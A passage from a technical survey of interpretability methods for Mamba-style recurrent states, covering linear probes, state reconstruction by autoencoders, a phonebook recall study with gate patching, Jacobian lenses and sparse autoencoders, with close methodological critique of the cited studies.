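The experimenter then has to choose how to apply the probe to the state matrix. Flattening the matrix keeps everything, which in Mamba-2 2.7B means 8,192 inputs per head. Restricting $W$ to an outer product cuts the number of weights per head to 64 + 128 = 192. Using the layer's own read gives 64 inputs per head but, like a probe on the residual stream, misses whatever the current query doesn't retrieve. Averaging over the key columns also gives 64 inputs per head, but it can destroy the signal.

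Suppose a head has one value channel and two key channels, so its state is a pair of numbers. If positive reviews leave the state at $(5, 1)$, negative reviews leave it at $(5, -1)$, and every query is $(1, 0)$, the read returns 5 in both cases. A probe with weights $(0, 1)$ would still classify every review correctly, using a number that never affects the model's output.

Suppose instead that positive reviews leave $(1, -1)$ in the state and negative ones leave $(-1, 1)$. The same query returns 1 or −1, so the model can tell them apart. But the average of the two columns is 0 for both kinds of review, so no probe on that average can beat chance. Averaging the columns is the same as reading the state with the query $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, and the model may never compute a query like that.

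Trained models do have state columns that they hardly use. Menezes and Kyrillidis (2026), in *GHOST*, score column $i$ of a Mamba-2 state by how much it holds and how strongly queries read it:

$$\text{score}_i \propto \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t \sum_p S_{t,p,i}^2\; q_{t,i}^2}\,,$$

where $p$ runs over the value channels. Removing the lower-scoring half of the columns raised perplexity by only about one point. A flattened probe has full access to these columns anyway. However, when Shang and colleagues reran this pruning, the models lost about a third of their five-digit recall on average, so a column that matters little for ordinary text may still matter for recall.

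The directions that matter can also be combinations of columns. Shang and colleagues compute the average of $k_t k_t^\top$ and of $q_t q_t^\top$ over sample text and rank directions by how strongly the model writes to and reads from them. Keeping half of the directions, with more for the layers that need them, preserved 97% of the recall. The same ranking could reduce a probe's inputs to directions that the model's queries reach.

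### Centring the states and controlling for their size

In the Mamba-2 models that Shang and colleagues measured, a single direction held 87% to 93% of the energy (the sum of squared entries) in the typical head's state. That direction nearly matches the average key and recurs across texts. They liken it to a running mean of the context, which does not record which key goes with which value. The content lies in directions with much less energy.

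A shared component like this makes states look alike even when they are linearly separable. The states $(100, 1)$ and $(100, -1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but the second number separates them perfectly. Subtracting their mean, $(100, 0)$, changes the cosine to −1. A linear probe with an offset can also separate the original states, but gradient descent trains it slowly because the loss curves about 10,000 times more steeply along the first axis than along the second. Compressing the uncentred states to their highest-energy direction would be worse, because it would keep the 100 and discard the second number, which carries the label.

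A probe with so many inputs can still overfit after centring. The experimenter has to score it on texts that contributed no states to the training set, because neighbouring states in a text are nearly identical.

Two further controls help interpret the score. One is to train the same probe on shuffled targets. *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) did this for another model with a matrix state, using ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to reconstruct the value that the model had to recall. When the probe was given the state's response to the true query, its reconstructions had a mean cosine of 0.167 with the correct values, against 0.104 for the probe trained on shuffled targets. When it was given the model's last hidden vector, the figures were 0.894 and 0.094. A linear probe could thus easily extract the value at the end of the model but could barely find it in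 the state's response. The study chose the strength of the penalty on its evaluation data, so the figures are slightly optimistic.

The other control is an untrained model. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) used a randomly initialised GPT as a baseline when probing a transformer for the positions of Othello pieces. This baseline matters even more for recurrent states, because a recurrent layer with random weights still writes every token to its state, and a large probe may recover recent tokens from it.

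### An apparently empty state in Mamba-130M

Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, tested whether Mamba's state could serve as a ready-made summary of a sentence. They froze Mamba-130M and trained classifiers with one hidden layer on several kinds of vector. The "final state" was the state at the end of the text, averaged over its 16 columns. The others were the output after gating and projection, either taken at the end of each 32-token patch or averaged over all tokens. They ran the same tests on RoBERTa-base, a transformer of similar size that reads text in both directions.

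The five benchmarks were SST-2 (sentiment of short reviews), CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable), MRPC (whether two sentences are paraphrases), STS-B (how similar two sentences are) and IMDb (sentiment of long reviews). STS-B involved no training. Its score is the rank correlation between human similarity ratings and the cosine of the two sentences' vectors. The last column gives the mean cosine across the STS-B sentence pairs.

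| Vector | SST-2, accuracy | CoLA, Matthews correlation | MRPC, accuracy | STS-B, rank correlation | IMDb, accuracy | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, outputs at patch ends | 80.5% | 0.246 | 73.0% | 0.316 | 73.7% | 0.9999 |
| Mamba, mean of outputs | 84.4% | 0.253 | 71.4% | 0.236 | 87.2% | 0.9966 |
| Mamba, averaged final state | 79.0% | 0.000 | 69.9% | 0.281 | not reported | 0.9992 |
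| RoBERTa, mean of outputs | 87.7% | 0.475 | 76.6% | 0.650 | 90.5% | 0.9839 |

On CoLA, the probe on the final state labelled all 1,043 validation sentences acceptable, including the 322 that were not. Its Matthews correlation was 0, no better than chance, with all three random seeds. Wagh and Singh report a mean cosine similarity of 0.9999 over 1,000 sampled pairs of states. They argue that the probe therefore receives an almost constant input and can only learn the majority class. They suspect that Mamba's slow decay and shared key projection push every text's state in the same direction.

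The paper's own results contradict the claim that the input is effectively constant. SST-2's two classes are nearly equal in size, so a classifier with a constant input would score about 50%, but the probe on the final state scored 79.0%. The 29-point gap comes from a single seed but is too large to be noise. On STS-B, the final state did better than the mean of the outputs. The outputs at patch ends had a higher mean cosine than the final state yet reached 0.246 on CoLA, so high cosine alone can't explain the failure.

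The setup offers other explanations. Averaging over the 16 columns is equivalent to reading the state once with fixed, equal weights, which may cancel whatever distinguishes acceptable sentences. The classifier's initial normalisation step rescales each vector by its own mean and spread but leaves the component that all texts share. Wagh and Singh also point out that the first entries of two unrelated sentences' states differ only in the third or fourth decimal place, but the entries are so small that one such pair, −0.0032 and −0.0033, differs by 3%.

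They do not specify which layer's state they used or whether the model had processed padding tokens after the sentence. A long run of identical padding would make the final states of short sentences more alike.

Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives the inner width of Mamba-130M as 2,048, but that is the inner width of the 370M model. The 130M model's is 1,536, double its width of 768. The mean cosine for averaged outputs is 0.9966 on STS-B but 0.453 on ten unrelated sentences, while the mean cosine for the final state is 0.9992 on STS-B and 0.9999 on the ten sentences. The different texts may explain part of this. But the paper presents the contrast between a uniform state and varied outputs as a property of the model, and that contrast almost disappears on STS-B.

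The experiment shows only that one averaged, uncentred version of the state failed on CoLA. A fairer test would flatten the state to its 24,576 numbers, centre them and try each of the 24 layers.

The same model's states are certainly not empty, since another study rebuilt much of the input text from them.

### Rebuilding the text from the state

Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, used a much more powerful probe. They ran a frozen Mamba on a text and copied its final recurrent states and convolution memories into a second Mamba, the decoder, which they trained to reproduce the text. They tested models from 130M to 1.4B parameters and trained a separate decoder for each text length from 4 to 256 tokens. The decoder outputs ordinary text, so there is no dictionary of directions to interpret, as there is with a sparse autoencoder.

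They scored the reconstructions by ROUGE F1, which measures overlap with the original text and is 100 for a perfect match. The 130M model scored 98.6 on texts of 4 tokens, 85.0 at 128 tokens and 66.6 at 256. The score at 4 tokens is weak evidence about the recurrent state, because the convolution memory keeps the last four inputs of every layer and could supply the whole text. That memory is too short to supply 128 tokens, so the recurrent states must have carried much of the content at that length.

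The size of the state doesn't explain the losses at 256 tokens. The 130M model's state contains 589,824 numbers in total, while 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 take at most about 4,000 bits to store. Either the model doesn't store all of the text in recoverable form, or the decoder fails to recover it.

Hossain and colleagues then looked at which words went missing. They define a token's omission rate as

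$$1 - \frac{\text{occurrences in the reconstruction}}{\text{occurrences in the original}} .$$

In news text, numbers had the highest rate of any part of speech, at 50.8% for the 130M model and 22.7% for the 1.4B model. Organisations had the worst rate of any type of named entity, at 35.8% and 12.3%. With 256-token passages, the 130M model scored 41.6 on mathematics problems against 69.7 on web text, and 59.7 on tweets in African American Vernacular English against 65.3 on their Standard American English equivalents. It scored 0.5 on random sequences of numbers.

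Hossain and colleagues conclude that Mamba's memory is selective and link this to its training data. In a sample of that data, each distinct number occurred 14 times on average and each distinct determiner about 16,000 times.

This evidence is confounded, however, because the decoder is itself a language model. It can restore a missing "the" from context but can't guess a missing "42", so numbers would be omitted more often even if the state lost both kinds of word equally often. The same confound affects Hossain and colleagues' finding that texts with higher perplexity lose more tokens. They acknowledge that decoder errors may contribute, but argue that the effect is probably small because their method reproduces earlier findings on text length and model size. Those findings don't test whether the decoder guesses some kinds of word better than others. Running the decoder on another text's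 state, or on a blank one, would show how much it gets right by guessing.

One of these replications is also unclear about where the model makes errors. The paper states that the model omits early tokens up to six times as often as late ones, but a figure caption reports more errors at later positions. Both could be true if one skipped token shifts everything after it out of place, but the paper doesn't give this explanation.

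A test with repeated tokens shows more clearly that a state can keep one property of a text and lose another. When the text was one token repeated 4 to 256 times, the decoder produced the right token in at least 92% of cases at every length, but it usually got the count right only at four repetitions. At longer lengths, it mostly kept generating until it reached the limit of 300 tokens.

These experiments all read states produced by next-token training. *EmbeddingRWKV* (2026) instead trains the matrix states of RWKV-7 to represent texts and reuses the stored states to rerank search results. Success with these states wouldn't show that ordinary RWKV-7 states work for the same tasks.

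### A phonebook with the question first

Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Beyond State Capacity*, combined probes with interventions to find out why Mamba-2 is bad at looking up information in its prompt. The usual explanation is that its fixed-size state fills up. To avoid this, they named a person before showing the model a phonebook, so in principle it needed to keep only one entry. The model then had to give that person's ten-digit number.

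Yarden and colleagues tested two models on the phonebook task: the 8B Mamba-2 model from *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* and Codestral-Mamba, a 7.3B model tuned for code. Both did worse as the phonebook grew. They then made a second version of the task with the word "target" in front of the relevant entry, which more than doubled the 8B model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

Yarden and colleagues replaced the phone numbers with 20 professions so that a linear probe could classify the answer. They captured states just after the target's profession and after later entries' professions. They flattened each layer's state into 1,048,576 inputs, so each layer's probe has about 21 million weights. They generated 15,000 prompts, trained on 80% of them, and kept all states from one prompt on the same side of the split. They also standardised each input using its mean and spread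 over 4,096 initial states, which removes the component that dominates uncentred states.

The probes recovered the target's profession more accurately with the flag than without it, and from much earlier layers. Both versions used the same probe with the same number of inputs, so overfitting alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Yarden and colleagues infer that without the flag the model fails to store the target properly, but the probe results alone don't show this. The state may also contain other people's professions, each under a key that depends on the person's name. The model can form a query from the name it has to match, but a linear probe can't, because it uses the same weights for every prompt. If the flag gives every target entry a similar key, the probe could do better with the flag even if the model stores the profession equally well without it. Interventions on the gates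 provide better evidence.

**Patching and scaling the gates.** Yarden and colleagues recorded the step sizes $\Delta_t$ at the ten digits of the target's number in the flagged prompt. They then ran the unflagged prompt with these values substituted at the same ten tokens, in all layers. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. Substituting the unflagged prompt's values into the flagged prompt lowered accuracy to the unflagged level.

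They also multiplied the unflagged prompt's own step sizes at these ten tokens by a constant. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the constant was large enough and close to zero when it was small enough. So the 8B model can carry ten digits through the rest of a 150-entry phonebook and retrieve them at the end if it writes them strongly enough. This is good evidence that state size isn't the limit here. Scaling requires knowing in advance which entry is the target, so it is useful for diagnosis but isn't a practical fix.

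Mamba doesn't set these gates correctly by itself. It computes them from the current token's vector, so that vector has to encode that the entry is relevant. To test when it does, Yarden and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer, on the last digit of every entry, to distinguish the target from the other entries. The probe succeeded after one or two layers with the flag, but its performance levelled off only after nearly ten without it.

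They trained the same kind of probe on the gates, which form a vector with one value per head. In both versions, relevance started to become readable from the gates at about the layer where it appeared in the token's vector, but it was fully readable only about ten layers later. The gates are little more than a linear projection of the token's vector, so the information was available to them earlier, but the projection's learned weights evidently extracted it poorly in those layers.

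To see which layers mattered, Yarden and colleagues patched the gates in layer 1, then in layers 1 and 2, and so on up the stack. Accuracy kept improving over a range of early-to-middle layers. Throughout this range, a probe could already read relevance from the token's vector, but in the earlier part the gates didn't yet reflect it properly, so some of the layers that needed to store the number processed it with poorly set gates.

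Patching the token's whole vector, which corrects the keys and queries as well as the gates, produced a very similar curve. This suggests that the gates are the main problem, at least on this synthetic task. Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the delay comes from training that rewards mostly local prediction or from the design, in which each gate depends on a single token's vector.

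## Translating the state into words with a Jacobian lens

A linear probe tests for one property at a time, and someone has to choose that property and label examples of it. A lens ranks the whole vocabulary, so it can reveal a word nobody thought to look for. The logit lens and the tuned lens can't take a recurrent state as input, but the Jacobian lens can, because it estimates how a change in the state would affect the end of the model. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, introduced it for transformers in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Wang and Reid then built versions for the recurrent states of Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3.

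### From derivatives to words

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. If raising the fifth number of a residual vector by 0.01 raises the ninth number of the final residual vector by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. The lens uses such tables in three steps:

1. Run the model on a passage and differentiate the final residual vectors with respect to the residual vector at one layer and token. A change there affects the final vector at the same token and, through the memories of the higher layers, the final vectors at later tokens. Add up these effects.
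2. Do this for many tokens and passages, and average the results into one matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer.
3. To read an activation, multiply it by $J_\ell$, which carries it into the coordinates of the final layer, and decode the product with the logit lens.

With $z_u$ for the final residual vector at token $u$, before the last normalisation,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial h^{(\ell)}_t}\sum_{u\ge t} z_u\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(J_\ell h).$$

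The Jacobian lens replaces the tuned lens's matrix $A_\ell$ with $J_\ell$, which is computed from derivatives rather than trained on the model's predictions. This matters when the word of interest is an intermediate step rather than the answer. On a question that requires identifying Mars to reach the answer "red", the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onward.

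Next-token prediction is therefore a poor test of this lens. On Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens matched the model's output worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports the opposite result for the transformer Qwen. At layer 36, the Jacobian lens gave the actual next token an average probability of 0.019, and the logit lens gave it 0.003. Neither comparison measures how well the lens finds words the model uses on the way to its answer.

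Gurnee and colleagues average the derivative over passages to separate a general tendency to say a word from its use in one passage. By Stein's lemma, if activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the averaged derivative would also equal the weights of the best linear prediction of the output. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) builds on this result to work out how the lens differs from the best linear readout when the activations aren't Gaussian or the model isn't linear.

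Averaging can also hide information. Suppose an output equals $x^2$ and $x$ is distributed symmetrically around zero. The derivative, $2x$, then averages to zero even though $x$ fully determines the output. In Mamba-2's residual stream, the derivatives vary a lot between texts. Wang and Reid computed exact Jacobians within a single token at 200 positions, each in a different passage. The mean cosine similarity between pairs of Jacobians rose with depth, from 0.033 in the first layer to 0.161 halfway up the stack and 0.537 near the top. In the early layers, the average can resemble very few of the individual Jacobians, so a word's absence from the lens output there is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

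### Two versions for the state

To apply the lens to a recurrent state, the experimenter flattens the state into a vector and differentiates with respect to that vector. The resulting Jacobian maps the state directly into final residual coordinates, and the decoding step stays the same. The state can affect the output through the current token's read or by staying in memory until a later read, so Wang and Reid fit two versions of the lens.

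| Lens | Starting point | Routes to the final vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Residual | the layer's output vector at token $t$ | the higher layers at token $t$ and, through their memories, at later tokens |
| Full-path state | the layer's state just after token $t$ | the read at token $t$ and all later reads by the same layer, each continuing through the higher layers |
| Readout-only state | the layer's state just after token $t$ | only the read at token $t$, continuing through the higher layers |

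The readout-only lens leaves out only the effects that the layer's own state carries forward. It still includes other effects on later tokens, because the current readout changes what the higher layers write to their own states.

For one head of Mamba-2, the difference is easy to write down. Take a single coordinate of the summed final vectors, and let $u_t$ be its derivative with respect to the head's read $y_t = S_t q_t$. The derivative with respect to the state is then

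$$D_t = u_t q_t^\top + \alpha_{t+1}\, u_{t+1} q_{t+1}^\top + \alpha_{t+1}\alpha_{t+2}\, u_{t+2} q_{t+2}^\top + \cdots$$

The full-path lens averages $D_t$, and the readout-only lens averages only its first term. Suppose the state is a single number with a retention of 0.9 and every $u$ is 1. If the queries at three successive tokens are 0, 0 and 1, and the state is not read again, the readout-only derivative at the first token is 0 and the full-path derivative is 0.81.

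Over a whole passage, the two versions differ less than this example suggests. Summing $D_t$ over tokens counts each term $u_t q_t^\top$ once for every earlier token whose state it could have read, discounted by decay. Wang and Reid use this to avoid storing a table per token. Apart from the tokens they exclude, the weight on each term is

$$w_t = \alpha_t w_{t-1} + 1 .$$

With a constant retention of 0.9, the weight levels off near 10. With 0.99, it would approach 100, but it reaches only about 67 by the end of a 128-token passage. So if retention were constant, the full-path lens would be much the same as the readout-only lens with extra weight on the heads with high retention. Real retention varies with the token, which makes the two lenses differ more.

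Both are fixed linear maps, so the score they give a word before normalisation is a weighted sum of state entries. Like a linear probe, they may miss content that the model can retrieve with a query it computes from the text.

Wang and Reid fitted all their lenses on 1,000 Wikipedia passages from WikiText-103. They excluded the first 16 tokens and the last token of each passage from the averages, so a 128-token passage contributes 111 positions. A state lens for one layer of Mamba-2 has about 1.7 billion entries (2,560 × 655,360), while a residual lens has 6.6 million. The fitting uses no labels, so the extra entries can't overfit to them, but they can still be noisy. On Sonnet 4.5, ten passages were enough for the residual lens to beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens, but the state lens may need more because it has far more entries to estimate.

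### Finding words that the prompt leaves out

To test a lens, an experimenter needs prompts for which the hidden intermediate word is known. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six families of them, and Wang and Reid used the same ones:

- multihop questions, such as the one that leads from the Space Needle through Seattle to Canada
- multilingual prompts, where a concept such as "large" comes before the answer in another language
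- arithmetic that depends on the order of operations
- poetry, with the lens applied at a line break
- associations, with the lens applied at a full stop
- misspelt words that the model has to correct

The score is based on each hidden word's best rank in any layer. It is the area under the curve of the share of words that rank in the top $k$, for every $k$ from 1 to 100, with $k$ on a logarithmic scale. The score is 1 if every word ranks first in some layer and 0 if none enters the top 100. A lens that always put the word in tenth place would score about 0.5. The score does not measure whether the model answers correctly.

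Using a lens's best result across 63 layers gives it many chances to produce the word by luck. As a control, Wang and Reid applied a fixed shuffle to the state's coordinates before applying the lens, which keeps the number of inputs the same but pairs coordinates with the wrong weights. The table gives their scores for Mamba-2 2.7B.

| Family | Residual, Jacobian lens | Residual, logit lens | Residual, tuned lens | State, full-path lens | Shuffled state |
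|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.557 | 0.021 |
| Multilingual | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.615 | 0.056 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.795 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.101 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.237 | 0.022 |
| Typo | 0.303 | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.706 | 0.040 |

The state scores higher than any residual lens in every prompt family. Its lead over the best residual lens is 0.08 for multihop, 0.17 for multilingual, 0.13 for order of operations, 0.05 for poetry, 0.18 for association and 0.40 for typos. Its lead over the residual Jacobian lens is larger for multilingual prompts, order of operations and poetry, because another residual lens scores higher there. On order of operations, the state leads the residual Jacobian lens by 0.335 but the tuned lens by only 0.129. Wang and Reid don't claim that every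 difference is statistically significant, and the arithmetic family has only 55 prompts.

Poetry is the weakest case. The best residual score equals the shuffled state's score, and the real state does only 0.05 better.

The large lead on typos isn't evidence that the state holds information from earlier in the text. The lens reads the state after the current token's write, and for typos, that write adds the correction. Reading the state from before the write gives the same qualitative result in the other five families but not in the typo family.

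The comparison also gives the state an advantage because the state summarises the whole prompt, while the residual vector belongs to one token. Recording the residual readout at every token might reveal many of the same words earlier in the prompt. The scores measure what an observer can learn at a single moment, which is what matters to someone who starts reading late in a text and has only the model's current memory.

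All the scored concepts also have names that fit in one token. For Mamba-2, 394 of the 428 multilingual concepts met this requirement. Gurnee and colleagues report that the lens showed the multi-token word "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". The lens may completely miss a concept without a one-token name, even if the model represents it clearly.

### Does one huge coordinate spoil the residual lens?

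The residual Jacobian lens scores surprisingly low on Mamba-2's arithmetic. On order of operations in Pythia 2.8B, a transformer of similar size, it scored 0.736, compared with 0.674 for the tuned lens and 0.583 for the logit lens. On Mamba-2, the tuned lens (0.666) and logit lens (0.647) scored about as well as they had on Pythia, but the Jacobian lens scored only 0.460. Perhaps Mamba-2's residual stream holds the words just as well as the state does, and the Jacobian lens reads it poorly.

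Coordinate 2107 of the residual stream could make words harder to tell apart with the lens. In the middle of the network, its typical size is 128 times that of the median coordinate, and across layers 16 to 48 it accounts for an average of 85% of the residual vector's squared length. In the fitted lens, row 2107, which produces that coordinate of the output, contributes 12% to 34% of the matrix's norm, so the directions for many different words share a large component.

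Wang and Reid set that row to zero and scored the lens again. The multihop score fell from 0.475 to 0.443, multilingual from 0.362 to 0.335, and order of operations from 0.460 to 0.417. Poetry rose from 0.029 to 0.045, and the other two families moved by about 0.001. So the row helps recovery on balance, and the state stays ahead in all six families without it.

This test covers only the lens's output. The input activation still has its huge coordinate, which the lens multiplies by column 2107 and adds to every readout. If that coordinate is nearly the same for all tokens, the lens adds nearly the same vector each time. Zeroing the column, or subtracting the mean activation before applying the lens, would test this part of the explanation.

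Mamba-1 provides better evidence that the state can have an advantage without a huge residual coordinate. No single coordinate dominates its residual stream, and the largest ones together make up only about 20% of the squared length. Its state still beat the residual Jacobian lens in five of the six families. A huge residual coordinate may still lower some of Mamba-2's scores.

### Reading both at once

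Both kinds of lens map into the same final coordinates, so their outputs can be added without fitting anything new. If $r_h$ is the lens's output for the residual vector and $r_s$ its output for the state, the joint readout decodes either the plain sum $r_h + r_s$ or the normalised sum

$$\frac{r_h}{\lVert r_h\rVert} + \frac{r_s}{\lVert r_s\rVert},$$

which keeps the longer vector from drowning out the shorter one. The last column of the table replaces the state's contribution to the normalised sum with one from a shuffled state.

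| Family, Mamba-2 | State | Residual Jacobian lens | Both, normalised | Residual and shuffled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | 0.557 | 0.475 | 0.679 | 0.431 |
| Multilingual | 0.615 | 0.362 | 0.647 | 0.312 |
| Order of operations | 0.795 | 0.460 | 0.807 | 0.515 |
| Poetry | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.114 | 0.092 |
| Association | 0.237 | 0.058 | 0.231 | 0.117 |
| Typo | 0.706 | 0.303 | 0.714 | 0.350 |

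The normalised sum scores higher than either of its parts in every family except association, where adding the weak residual readout lowers the score slightly, from 0.237 to 0.231. It scores much higher than the state alone only on multihop. The plain sum scores higher than the state alone in only two families.

Adding a shuffled state raised the residual stream's score in four families, including from 0.029 to 0.092 for poetry. Some of the gain from adding the real state in those families may therefore not come from its content. The joint readout beats the shuffled control by only 0.022 for poetry, compared with 0.248 for multihop.

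For each layer, Wang and Reid selected the 16 output directions on which the residual and state lenses agree most closely. In the middle half of Mamba-2, these carried 55% of the residual lens's energy and 66% of the state lens's. Keeping only those 16 directions lowered the joint multihop score from 0.679 to 0.233. Removing them and keeping the other 2,544 lowered it only to 0.643 and raised the typo score from 0.714 to 0.782. The directions along which the final vectors respond most strongly evidently aren't the ones that best tell words apart. Similarly, the highest-energy direction in Mamba-2's uncentred states carries little of the content.

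### Other models and depth

Wang and Reid repeated the tests on Mamba-1 2.8B and on the SISO and MIMO versions of Mamba-3 1.5B, which differ in how many inputs and outputs the recurrence handles at once. In each family, they compared the residual Jacobian lens with whichever state lens did better. They also tested the plain sum.

| Model | Families where the state beats the residual Jacobian lens | Families where the plain sum beats it |
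|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B, SISO | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Mamba-3 1.5B, MIMO | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The first column is biased towards the state because it uses the better state lens for each family. The residual Jacobian lens can also be a weak baseline, as it is in Mamba-2. Still, the state does well in all four models. Differences between the rows are weak evidence about architecture, because the models also differ in size, tokeniser, training and general ability.

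They are also small models, and nobody knows yet whether the pattern holds at larger scale. The biggest model in the study, NVIDIA's 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5, is a hybrid. Its residual Jacobian lens beat the logit lens in only one family, and adding the state improved the residual score in four. Neither lens reads the model's key-value cache, so these results leave out one place where a hybrid stores information about earlier text.

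The state's lead doesn't depend on choosing the best layer from the whole model. When Wang and Reid restricted both sites to the middle half of Mamba-2's layers, the state scored 0.444 on multihop, compared with 0.313 for the residual Jacobian lens, and 0.589 on order of operations, compared with 0.266. The state also led in the other four families. In Mamba-1 and both Mamba-3 models, it led in every family except typos.

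Across the three generations of Mamba, the multihop, multilingual and arithmetic words became most readable at an earlier layer in the state than in the residual stream. Typo corrections often appeared earlier in the residual stream. A researcher who can examine only a few layers should therefore choose them separately for the state and the residual stream.

### Following "Seattle" from token to token

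The state lens can reveal a word at tokens where the residual lens does not, as it did on the Space Needle prompt from the discussion of residual probes, which Mamba-2 answered correctly. "Seattle" dropped from first place in the residual lens partway through the question and returned at the last token, in a layer above 28 (counting from 0). In the state of layer 28, it stayed in first place throughout.

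The way the state updates helps explain why the word can stay first for so long. Within a Mamba-2 head, decay shrinks all the old content by the same factor, and the final normalisation removes the overall scale, so decay by itself hardly changes the ranking. "Seattle" stays first until later writes push something else above it. A residual vector doesn't carry over in this way, because the model computes a new one for every token. Ranking first also doesn't show that a word is still strong in the state, since it could have faded to a small fraction of its original size and still rank first if little else of note has been written.

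The ranks also do not prove that layer 28's state supplied the word at the end. Other layers' states may have held it too, and the model may have used a form of the information that no lens shows. Testing whether layer 28's state supplied the word requires changing that state and checking whether the answer changes.

However, only the residual lens finds "May", the hidden word in the emerald question. Wang and Reid therefore reject a general rule that the state takes over every concept once it fades from the residual stream. They chose both prompts as illustrations and report no figure for how often concepts persist across the full set of multihop prompts.

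### How much of a list stays readable

For a broader measure, Wang and Reid had the models read ten 80-word lists, without asking them to recall anything. One list had 20 countries, then 20 first names, 20 surnames and 20 cities. After each word, Wang and Reid counted how many of the words read so far appeared in the state lens's top five at any layer. For that list, the count in Mamba-3 was 6 after 20 words, 6 after 40, 5 after 60 and 9 after all 80.

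Over the last quarter of each list, the state lens found an average of 7.5 earlier words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2, 5.9 in Mamba-3 (SISO) and 3.1 in Nemotron. The residual lens found an average of 2.1 in Pythia. Comparing the state and the residual stream within each model is more informative. The published ranges for the two sites together imply residual counts of about 0.8 in Mamba-1, 0.5 in Mamba-2 and 1.0 in Mamba-3, though those counts may cover fewer layers than the state counts.

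The state count depends heavily on how many layers are read. With 23 of Mamba-2's layers, it was 3.1 instead of 6.7. In Mamba-1, it was only 0.3 with a sparse selection of layers and rose to 7.5 with all 63. More layers give a word more chances to reach a top five, since 23 layers offer 115 places and 63 offer 315. Different layers also hold different words, so reading only a few will miss much of what the lens could recover.

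Counting with a procedure called gradient pursuit gives higher numbers. It rebuilds the lens's output for a state as a positive combination of at most 25 word directions, and the researcher counts how many of those words are on the list. When Wang and Reid read all the layers, they found 18.6 earlier words in Mamba-2 and 18.7 in Mamba-1. Reading only 23 layers of Mamba-2 had given 10.1. Such uneven coverage had made newer generations of Mamba appear to hold more words than older ones, a trend that disappeared with full coverage.

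None of these counts measures the model's memory capacity. The lens can miss words that the model could still retrieve with the right query, and it can also score hits on words that only match the topic. If the model is reading a list of cities, a lens that ranks all city names highly will score hits on some the model has already read. Subtracting the count for equally common cities that weren't on the list would separate memory of the list from the effect of topic.

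## Sparse autoencoders on layer vectors and on writes to the state

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions from a model's activations, so it doesn't need labelled examples as a probe does, and it isn't limited to single vocabulary words as a lens is. An SAE works the same way on Mamba's residual stream as on a transformer's. The recurrent state needs a dictionary of a different shape, because each token adds a matrix to it rather than a vector.

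### Features in Mamba's residual stream

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained SAEs on Mamba-130M and on Pythia-160M, a transformer with the same tokeniser and training data. Both models have residual vectors of 768 numbers. Each SAE takes the residual stream after one layer as input, which makes 24 SAEs for Mamba and 12 for Pythia, and each has a dictionary of 24,576 directions. For a residual vector $h$, an SAE computes

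$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

Training brings $\hat h$ close to $h$ while penalising the sum of the activations $f_i$, so that only a few are above zero for each token. A feature is a direction $d_i$ together with its activation $f_i$.

Directions in two different models have no common coordinates, so Wang and colleagues compared when the features were active instead. They ran both models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature in any layer whose activations correlated with it most:

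$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\big(f_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, f_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big).$$

The average was 0.74. Features would not match perfectly even between models of the same architecture, so the study also measured two same-architecture baselines. The average was 0.76 against a second Pythia trained from a different random seed, and 0.81 against a second set of SAEs trained on the same Pythia. By this measure, replacing the transformer with Mamba weakens the matches only a little more than retraining the transformer does. Taking the maximum favours Mamba slightly, because its 24 SAEs have about 590,000 candidate features and the second Pythia's 12 have about 295,000. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with RWKV and report that it supports the same conclusion.

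This similarity reveals little about memory. The pairs with correlations near 1 were mostly features that fire on one particular token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending, while the more abstract pairs typically fell between 0.3 and 0.8. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) describes a bias towards shallow, token-specific features as a general fault of standard SAEs. A residual vector starts as the embedding of the current token, so any model can have such features. A feature for the word "drawer" would match between Mamba and Pythia whether or not either model has stored what is in the drawer. Like a residual probe, a residual feature can reflect earlier text only after a layer has read information about that text from memory.

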